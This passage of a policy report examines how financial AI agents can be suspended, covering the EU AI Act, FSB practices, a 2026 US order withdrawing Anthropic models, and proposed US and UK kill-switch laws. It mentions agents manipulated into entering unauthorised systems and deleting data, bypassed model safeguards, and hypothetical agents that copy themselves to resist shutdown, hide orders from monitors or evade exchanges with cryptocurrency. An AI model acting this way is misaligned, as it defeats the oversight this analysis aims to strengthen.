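The harder problem is that exchanges can stop only those who use them. A thief eventually wants dollars or a house, but an agent that needs only computing time can buy it with cryptocurrency and may never use an exchange. Such an agent could keep running, though it would be cut off from most of the economy because few landlords, employers or suppliers use ether.

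How long an agent could keep running depends partly on which currency it holds. If it keeps its savings in stablecoins, it relies on the issuer not freezing them. No issuer can freeze ether, but its price can fall. An agent with $10,000 in ether and computing bills of $1,000 a month could run for ten months if the price held steady, or five if the price halved on the first day.

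## What AI law and financial supervisors ask of firms

Supervisors could require the banks and insurers they already oversee to be able to stop their AI agents, but few have done so. The clearest such duty, in the EU's AI Act, does not apply until December 2027 and covers neither trading nor payments. Other authorities have mostly issued guidance that recommends human oversight and lets each firm decide whether this includes a way to suspend an agent. The main exception is algorithmic trading, where older rules require a kill function.

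### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, for example, is a deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Under paragraph 4(e), they must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. If software that only scores loan applications is stopped, the unscored applications can wait for a human underwriter. An agent that also makes the offer and pays out the loan is harder to halt safely, because a customer may have accepted the offer and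 be about to exchange contracts on a house. The provider would have to plan for that customer when designing the stop. The provider has some latitude, since Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Under paragraph 5, a deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

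A reason to suspect a risk is enough to trigger this duty, but the risk must be to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank has to suspend a system that starts turning down loan applicants from one ethnic group. The bank could lose far more money if the system started approving people who will never repay, but its own losses would not trigger the duty.

Neither provision requires the deployer to practise using the stop button, and paragraph 5 sets no test for resuming use. Financial firms can meet the duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules in EU financial law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so it seems to leave the duty to suspend in place.

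Under Article 25, a bank also becomes the provider if it sets up a general-purpose model to score borrowers. It then has the provider's duties, including the duty to provide a way to stop the system, even though the model runs on the developer's computers. The bank could meet this duty with its own gate that sends applications to staff instead of the model.

### Loans and life insurance, but not trading

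Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and only two are specific to finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The Act therefore does not treat every trading agent as high-risk.

| What the AI does | On the Annex III list? |
|---|---|
| Scores a person's mortgage application | Yes |
| Scores a limited company's loan application | No, because the borrower is not an individual |
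| Prices a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Prices car or home insurance | No |
| Detects financial fraud | No, the credit-scoring entry exempts it |
| Trades shares or futures | No |
| Pays suppliers' invoices | No |

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which credit scoring nearly always does. Banks also use AI for purposes listed under other headings, such as screening job applicants.

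The list reflects how much a decision can affect a person's life, not how much money the system moves. It would exclude both the furniture maker's payments agent, which lost £45,000 in fifteen minutes, and an agent trading billions for a hedge fund. The trading agent is still subject to the rules on kill functions, which have no equivalent for the payments agent.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

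Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to financial firms since January 2025, whether or not their AI is high-risk. It requires most of them to test their technology continuity plans at least once a year and to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical or important function. The act does not mention stopping an agent, but a firm that knows how it would manage without its model developer has already done much of the planning for a suspension.

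### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters, published a draft of 12 practices for firms that use AI. It published the final version on 15 October. The draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. It adds that people may find the agent's unauthorised actions difficult or impossible to override or put right, and that watching every decision in real time becomes impractical as firms use more agents.

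Despite its warnings, the draft's tenth practice, human oversight, does not require firms to have a way to stop an agent. The draft lists six common forms of oversight and lets firms choose whichever suit the risk, so a firm could instead have people approve every decision. One of the six is a "kill switch", which the draft defines broadly enough to include both a complete shutdown and a gradual handover from the agent to people. A bank could, for example, first stop an agent paying new accounts, then stop payments above £1,000, and only then stop it altogether.

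The draft is more specific about agents that move money. It suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a set value, giving agents no direct access to payment systems, and keeping an audit trail. It also suggests checking whether reviewers approve everything an agent recommends, which would be a sign that they have stopped reading the recommendations.

The third practice covers inventories. According to the FSB, some large international banks track their AI in dedicated software, while some banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets. For agents, banks have added details such as the tools each one can use and its guardrails. Some banks certify an agent for use within set limits and then reuse it for several jobs. An inventory that lists only the jobs would be misleading in an emergency, because suspending the agent behind one job would stop the others too.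 The draft recommends recording who is accountable for each use and what it depends on, but its list does not include who may stop it.

These practices are not binding. The FSB states that they are not an international standard and that firms should apply them in proportion to their size and risks. However, the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), so a bank without an inventory could face difficult questions from its supervisor even if it has broken no rule.

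The final version is firmer on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

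The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who suspends a clerk can expect the clerk to stop work and explain what is unfinished, but an agent may do neither unless someone has built in those abilities. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A stop that a bank tested in March might therefore not cover a payment tool that the agent gained in June.

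### What respondents wanted changed

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* supports the general approach of the FSB's draft but is more explicit about stopping agents. It recommends that firms consider keeping the ability to "halt, suspend, constrain, override, or revoke an agent’s access", in proportion to risk. It also calls for firms to assess whether an agent can recognise a failed dependency, avoid retrying repeatedly, and return to a known safe state.

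JPMorgan Chase's main reservation is that many of the practices assume a firm has enough information and technical control to oversee its agents, when a firm that uses another company's agent may depend on what that company discloses and provides. For example, an insurer that rents a claims-handling agent with a pause button may have no way to find out whether the button also pauses the sub-agents, or whether the supplier has changed the model. The bank wants policymakers to expect minimum controls and adequate disclosure from the suppliers themselves.

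The FSB's draft leaves most of this work to the financial firm. It recommends contracts that give the firm rights to audit the supplier and obtain information from it. If the supplier still reveals too little, the draft recommends extra testing or closer human oversight, and if that is not enough, the firm can decide not to use the product. This approach is realistic for a bank of JPMorgan Chase's size, but a small lender can hardly dictate terms to OpenAI. JPMorgan Chase would benefit from its own proposal because suppliers would bear more of the cost, but smaller firms would probably benefit more.

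A bank needs its supplier's help to learn why an agent went wrong, but it can refuse the agent's payments at its own gateway without that help. It needs more help to stop an agent that does damage on the supplier's machines, for example by sending thousands of customers a misleading letter.

In *Response to Consultation*, Stephen T, a fraud specialist with two decades' experience in financial services, asked the FSB for firmer wording, stating that firms with high-risk agents should design, measure and test a way to deactivate them. Each firm would set a target time from the decision to full deactivation and hold regular drills. Revocation would have to cover every credential, open session, tool and sub-agent, because "deactivating the agent while its tokens remain live is not deactivation". The response also notes that none of the draft's case studies follows a misbehaving agent from detection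 to review.

JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, asked for "illustrative practices, rather than fixed technical requirements", because tools and standards for agents are still developing. Stephen T's proposal answers most of this objection, because it lets each firm choose its own target and applies only to material or high-risk agents. A single time limit for the whole industry would be a mistake, since sixty seconds might be too long for an agent that makes instant payments and pointless for one that summarises contracts. Supervisors could also check whether firms meet their own targets. A bank that aims for two minutes and takes forty in a drill has plainly failed. The changes that CNA reports in the final version include neither a time target nor a drill.

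Stephen T also identified a weakness in human approval, which the final version relies on more than the draft did. An attacker could flood reviewers with harmless requests until they approved everything by reflex, then slip in a fraudulent one. The response also describes a danger in stopping agents. If agents moved stolen money through many banks at once, the banks' automatic defences might simultaneously freeze assets and cut connections, leaving honest customers short of cash or delaying settlement.

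Another objection concerns the draft's recommendation that firms stay able to provide a service manually if the AI behind it fails. AI Standards Lab doubts that this will remain possible as staff lose the skills, a problem the Cambridge survey called "collective forgetting". In one of the FSB's case studies, a large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary assessments, and AI drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, down from one to three days. If the insurer suspended the system, roughly 190 requests every working day would go back to the slower process, and the underwriters who used to handle them might have moved to other work.

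AI Standards Lab also warns that models from different suppliers may still fail in the same way. A firm that switches to a reserve model might get the same error. The group suggests that supervisors look for these shared failures, because no single firm can see them.

### Switzerland, Singapore and the United States

National supervisors have been no more specific about stopping agents. In December 2026 FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, called for firms to strengthen their governance of autonomous AI, control which systems it can reach, and monitor what it does. FINMA is also examining when a person should review an agent's actions. EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* mentions no demand that firms have a way to stop an agent or test it. Controlling which systems an agent can reach would still make it easier to suspend.

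The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They cover board oversight, AI inventories, risk assessments for each use of AI, and controls such as human oversight, testing and monitoring. Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when judging how well a firm manages risk. The guidelines therefore cannot legally require firms to have a stop mechanism, test it or name its owner. MAS also convened Project MindForge, a group of financial and technology companies that published a toolkit in March 2026.

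On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators issued new guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. It replaces a 2011 standard on how banks should test and control the models they use. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) reports that the guidance is non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. The regulators have promised only a request for information on how banks use AI.

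As a result, a bank has detailed guidance for a conventional statistical model that estimates loan losses, but not for an agent that could pay out the loans. Agents are still subject to supervision despite the exclusion, since the regulators expect banks to apply their own risk controls to them. But SR 26-2 does not specify whether those controls should include a stop.

In the meantime, Duffus and May recommend two voluntary frameworks, one for financial firms that the US Treasury developed with the Cyber Risk Institute, and a general one from the standards agency NIST. The NIST framework, published in 2023, addresses suspension more directly than most of the supervisors do. It recommends that organisations have mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so.

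| | Does it bind firms? | Have a stop | Test the stop | Name an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 | Required | No separate duty to hold drills | Deployer must assign people with authority to oversee the system |
| FSB practices (June draft) | No | One of several options | AI scenarios in exercises, but no specific drill | Recommends recording who oversees each stage |
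| FINMA's call in December 2026 | Not reported as a new rule | Not reported | Not reported | Human responsibility in general |
| MAS guidelines | No | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| SR 26-2 | No | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents |
| NIST framework | No | Recommended | No specific drill | Recommended |

### Who may stop a bank's model

Duffus and May say that few banks can name the person authorised to stop a faulty AI system, but they give no figure. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks and so has an interest in finding them unprepared.

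The nearest evidence is a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, published in May 2026. Stephen T reports that 37.83% named reporting an AI failure to regulators as the AI risk their institution was least prepared for, and 34.35%, or about 79 people, named "kill-switch protocols". Duffus and May quote the combined figure of about 72%, which makes the kill-switch problem look about twice as common as the survey found.

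Even the lower figure does not measure how many banks have no one responsible for stopping a model. A well-prepared bank still has a weakest area, which may be stopping a model, while a bank with no plan might be more worried about reporting. Several respondents could also work for the same bank. The survey supports the more modest conclusion that many bankers consider stopping a model a weak point.

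In the UK, the FCA drew on its work with firms to publish examples of good and bad practice on 19 October 2026, without proposing new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, those firms had no clear route for escalating the problem or challenging a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The FCA's earlier review of ten trading firms had also found confusion over who owned which control. Those firms have had to maintain a kill function for years, so a legal duty to have one evidently does not ensure that people know who may use it.

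Duffus and May argue that a stop needs a named owner who can take the system offline, clear conditions for doing so and someone to explain the failure to the regulator. It also needs a tested fallback, because the switch has no practical effect if managers will not turn off a failing system when doing so would also stop an essential process.

The named owner may also lack the power to act, because banks generally get their AI from other companies. Duffus and May note that older software contracts typically do not give the bank the right to take a system offline. Their example is debt collection, which survey respondents ranked as the area where AI poses the greatest risk of harm to customers, roughly ten points ahead of lending. Annex III of the EU's AI Act does not list debt collection, so a European bank's collections agent would probably not need a stop button even after December 2027.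 If a supplier's agent began harassing people who had already paid, a bank without the right to take it offline could stop sending it new names, but would have to ask the supplier to stop the calls.

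## Government orders to switch off AI systems

A government may take a supplier's AI offline even when a bank that uses it has no right to do so. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, a model developer, to withdraw two models from every customer. The department relied on export law because Congress had not written a law for switching off AI models. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would provide one, and some British legislators want a similar power that also covers data centres. Each of these measures could affect financial firms' agents through the companies that supply the models or computers, although none was drafted with finance in mind.

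### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations that look for software weaknesses before attackers find them. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company needed a licence before it gave any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

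Americans also lost access to both models, although the order did not bar them from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique by the US think tank R Street Institute, points out that cloud customers do not state their nationality when they register and can easily disguise their location. Knowing customers' locations would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

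Agents make such a rule even harder to follow. A company's agent can send a request without a person present, and the developer sees only the company's API key, not whether the answer will go to an American, a Canadian or another agent. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may need controls on every internal tool and autonomous agent that passes requests to a restricted model.

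The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right about the other models, the order removed only one of several sources of the code.

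### Export law as an off switch

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

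Both grounds depend on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, which is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

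Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. The objection in the Harvard Law Review essay is that the order named the models, not particular answers. The military-intelligence ground also fits poorly with a ban on every foreign national. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

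Members of Congress had raised concerns earlier, in a letter sent on 18 June that called the order a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The department lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful. Even a strong legal argument gives little immediate help to an operator whose agent has lost its model, because the developer is likely to comply with the order before contesting it.

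Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An operator that restarted an agent on 1 July therefore had reason to test it first.

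### What happens to agents when a model disappears

If the furniture maker's payments agent had been using Fable 5 that Friday, its next request to the model would have failed, but the bank would still have sent the payments already scheduled. What happens to the rest of an agent's work depends on how the operator built the agent.

| How the operator built the agent | What happens when the developer withdraws the model |
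|---|---|
| It uses one model | It stops at its next request, perhaps halfway through a job |
| It switches automatically to another model | It carries on, possibly with a model nobody has tested for the job |
| Its sub-agents use different models | Some stop and others continue |
| It runs a downloaded copy of the model on the operator's own machines | It carries on as before |

Switching automatically to a reserve model keeps suppliers paid, but it can be risky for a trading agent. If the reserve model interprets the agent's notes differently, it might treat a hedge as an ordinary bet and sell it. A European trading firm would also have to decide whether the switch counts as a substantial update, because it must test such updates before use.

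No bank is known to have reported a failed payment or trade because of the June order. It helped that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few firms could have built anything important on it. The order also arrived after US and European stock markets had closed for the weekend, and Anthropic's other models kept working. If the order had come on a Tuesday morning and applied to a model that firms had used for a year, it could have interrupted thousands of agents mid-task at once.

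*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the restrictions were pushing banks outside the United States to plan to use more than one AI provider, because they feared losing access abruptly. Some European regulators had also reportedly raised concerns privately about dependence on a few companies.

Two other events that summer are easy to mistake for effects of the order. British banks complained in July that they lacked access to Mythos, but Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that most had never had it. JPMorgan Chase stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's models a few days after the order, a decision that NDTV's *After Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase Blocks Anthropic Access For Hong Kong Employees* attributes to the wording of the bank's licence.

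The effects were more immediate outside finance. *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology firms. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

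### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the June order and an OpenAI model's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's models. Lieu also listed financial transactions among the actions AI systems now carry out.

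The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would give the main powers to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring the companies it covers to be able to:

- stop a model answering requests
- end users' access to it
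- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down

The ability to suspend one account or pattern of use would suit finance best, because a developer could cut off one bank's faulty agent and leave everyone else's running.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model, disable one of its capabilities, or move work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Moving the work could help an operator whose agent is halfway through a hedge. Lieu's office presents the bill as establishing this graduated response, but the text only requires the secretary to consider it, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

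The secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred before ordering a company to act. The bill lists four types of incident. The financial examples are hypothetical and assume that the agent's model is large enough for the bill to cover.

| Covered incident | How it might happen in finance |
|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down | A trading agent copies itself to another machine when its operator tries to stop it |
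| Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Agents at thousands of firms pay the wrong accounts |
| The AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent disguises its orders so that a risk monitor misses them |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | An agent told to reduce risk starts gambling for profit |

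The $100 million threshold would exclude most failures at a single firm. Knight Capital's losses would have passed it in about ten minutes if its software had been the kind of AI the bill covers, but Citigroup's $48 million loss would not have. But the damage from one model might add up across its users. If agents at 10,000 firms each lost $10,000, the total would be $100 million, even if no firm or bank had noticed anything unusual. The bill does not define economic damage, so it is unclear whether a trading loss counts when another trader has gained the same amount.

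The other three types have no minimum loss, so under a literal reading, an agent that pursued an unintended goal and lost $500 would have caused a covered incident. The furniture maker's agent probably would not qualify, because it was still trying to pay suppliers but used false bank details. The main protection against an excessive response is the requirement that the secretary's order be proportionate.

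The bill would probably not have authorised the June shutdown. It allows an order only after a covered incident has happened outside structured testing. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5's safeguards, and the model was doing what they asked, not pursuing a goal of its own. Some covered incidents involve no damage, but requiring one is still stricter than the description given by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill. He said it would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

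### After an order

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the technical records of how the model was running. It would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm to the secretary that it had carried out the order. The secretary would then have to verify this, for example through an audit or inspection, and report to Congress. These duties would preserve only part of the evidence about a failed payments agent. The bill would not require the agent's operator to keep the altered supplier list, the invoices or the agent's own program, which would be on the operator's machines.

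The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. If the order arrived at nine on a Monday morning and the company used its full 48 hours, it might wait until nine the following Monday for an answer. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

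Under the bill, only the company that receives an order can ask for reconsideration or a court review. If the secretary told a model developer to suspend one bank's account, the bank would have to persuade the developer to object, and the developer might not want to challenge the government over one customer. The bill also sets no maximum length for an order and no criteria for lifting one.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in revenue would owe all of it after 25 days. However, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception would protect a company whose shutdown control failed during an emergency, as long as the company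 met that deadline.

### Would a bank be covered?

A bank that runs its own agent would almost certainly fall outside the bill. The bill covers only companies that operate a large AI model or a system that incorporates one, make that technology available to third parties, and earn at least $500 million a year from it, counting their affiliates' revenue. A model counts as large if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million.

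| Company | Offers the technology to third parties? | Earns $500 million a year from it? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker whose agent pays its bills | No | No | No |
| Bank whose agent pays the bank's own suppliers | No | No | No |
| Investment bank whose agent trades the bank's money | No | Possibly | No |
| Bank that offers customers an agent | Probably | Unlikely | Probably not |
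| Leading model developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the revenue a bank earned from AI would count under the bill, not its total revenue. Money saved by using AI would not count either, so a bank could replace thousands of clerks with agents without being covered by the bill. The bill does not specify whether commissions count as revenue from AI when a broker's customers trade through its agent.

The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year, so a later rule might cover some banks. Until then, an order could stop a bank's agent only through a covered company, usually the model developer. If the bank ran a downloaded model on its own machines, there might be nobody to receive the order.

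The bill gives financial regulators no part in the decision. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but not the Treasury, the Federal Reserve or the SEC. The secretary could therefore stop a model without knowing that several large brokers relied on it to manage their hedges. The bill requires the secretary to consider disruption only when writing the rule, although the requirement of proportionality might lead the secretary to consider it again before issuing an order.

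H.R. 9917 was introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July and is not law. The House record shows no other action on the bill, and no vote is known.

### Britain's proposals for data centres

In Britain, the debate has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential services from cyberattacks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause with support from 11 other MPs, including Conservatives. The clause, published as UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let ministers make regulations allowing them to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or makes available.

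Sobel's clause would allow ministers to act in an emergency if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and created a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Unlike H.R. 9917, the clause would allow ministers to act before the harm occurred.

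It also deals with practical matters that the American bill leaves out. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving an order and would have to practise carrying one out. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Ministers would have to explain their order to Parliament within seven days.

The clause offers less protection to the businesses affected. An operator could ask the High Court to cancel a measure or award compensation if ministers intervened directly to enforce the rules, for example by closing its premises. The clause gives no such right against the original shutdown order, so an operator would have to challenge that through ordinary judicial review. A bank that rented space in the data centre would have no specific right under the clause in either case.

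Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that Sobel's clause was before the Commons on 16 June, four days after the US order. The clause evidently did not get into the bill, because in September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled an amendment with a similar aim in the House of Lords. He argued that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown if a model malfunctioned.

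The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes its response that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government softened its position a little the following month. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that on 12 October the government announced it would explore strengthening the bill against risks from AI and look at how organisations could report near misses.

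On 26 October the Lords agreed to the government's own clause on AI agents, which would let the government collect information about an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent but doesn't provide for stopping anything. Miller argues in *Cyber security* that a company can't lose oversight it never had, and that organisations would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he would gain from stricter rules. But the minister also struggled to explain the clause. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

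### Where banks and exchanges stand in the British bill

The rules the bill amends do not cover banks or stock exchanges as such. They cover energy, transport, drinking water, health care, some internet infrastructure, online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing (Arzuaga, 2026, *A New Cyber Order*). The bill adds data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and businesses that control large electrical loads. The minister Kanishka Narayan defended this narrow scope, saying that the government had chosen services whose failure poses an imminent threat to life (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*). Lord Birt objected that the bill leaves out too much of the economy, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

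Some banks could still come under the bill because of their data centres. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as 1 megawatt of computing equipment for data centres that serve other companies and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. A large bank's own data centre might exceed the higher threshold. The bill would then require the bank to protect that data centre, but would not give ministers the shutdown power that Sobel wanted.

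The bill would affect most banks through their suppliers, because it covers cloud companies and commercial data centres. MPs debated it again in late November 2026, but royal assent, the final step before it becomes law, has not been confirmed.

### Essential services and models abroad

Critics can object that a shutdown power would harm people unconnected to the emergency. Suppose a British data centre houses a faulty trading agent, a hospital's patient records and the payment systems of two banks. Closing the building would stop the agent, but it would also leave doctors without records and bank customers without their wages. Stopping only the agent would be much better, but a data centre operator that rents out space and electricity may not know which customer's machine is running it.

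Supporters can answer that these powers are for emergencies in which essential services are already at risk, and that a rehearsed shutdown does less harm than an improvised one. The June order is good evidence for this. The US government lacked a specific power but acted anyway, under an export law that fitted badly, and customers lost the models with almost no notice. Anthropic itself accepted, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

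Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports H.R. 9917, also sees a commercial benefit in shutdown controls. He compares them to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers with reliable controls to win customers in riskier markets. This seems plausible for banks, which are unlikely to give an agent much money if they cannot stop it. But banks would want to operate the controls themselves, and H.R. 9917 would give that power to the developer and the government.

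The British government's point about models abroad is harder to answer. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing. If the furniture maker's agent uses a model in Virginia, closing a data centre in Slough will not affect the model. If the agent's program runs in Slough, the closure might stop it, but the operator could start a copy in Dublin. By contrast, the US order stopped British customers using Fable 5 without any decision by a British authority.

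A national power to switch off AI systems could still be useful if it didn't reach every model. Britain could stop an attack running on British machines, or order British companies to block an agent's access to their systems. Such a power would be incomplete, as the government argues, but so is a bank's power to block payments.

Each time the US orders an AI system switched off, it may reduce the number of foreign customers that later orders can reach. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage at first but encourage allies to depend less on American AI. The banks looking for alternative providers after June are an early sign of this. If they run downloaded models on their own machines, they will be safer from a foreign government's order, but no developer will be able to stop a faulty agent for them.

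For British banks, a more immediate option is to bring AI developers under financial supervision. Rohit Dhawan, a government adviser on AI in finance and head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group, suggested in July that Britain could designate them as critical suppliers to the financial sector, as it had just done with four US cloud companies. Dhawan wanted to make the developers more transparent and resilient. Supervisors could then ask how much warning banks would get before a model became unavailable, and whether the banks' agents could finish or hand over their work in that time.

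## Who may suspend an agent, and how that power is checked

Banks, brokers, exchanges, token issuers, model developers and governments can all cut off an AI agent or something it needs. But the rules behind these powers seldom specify who should act first, how sure that party must be, or what it owes if it is wrong. For most agents in finance, a sensible division of these powers would let the operator and its bank or broker act within seconds or minutes. Public authorities would intervene when the harm spreads beyond one firm, and courts would review the decision afterwards.

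### Perez's four dimensions and 1,213 incidents

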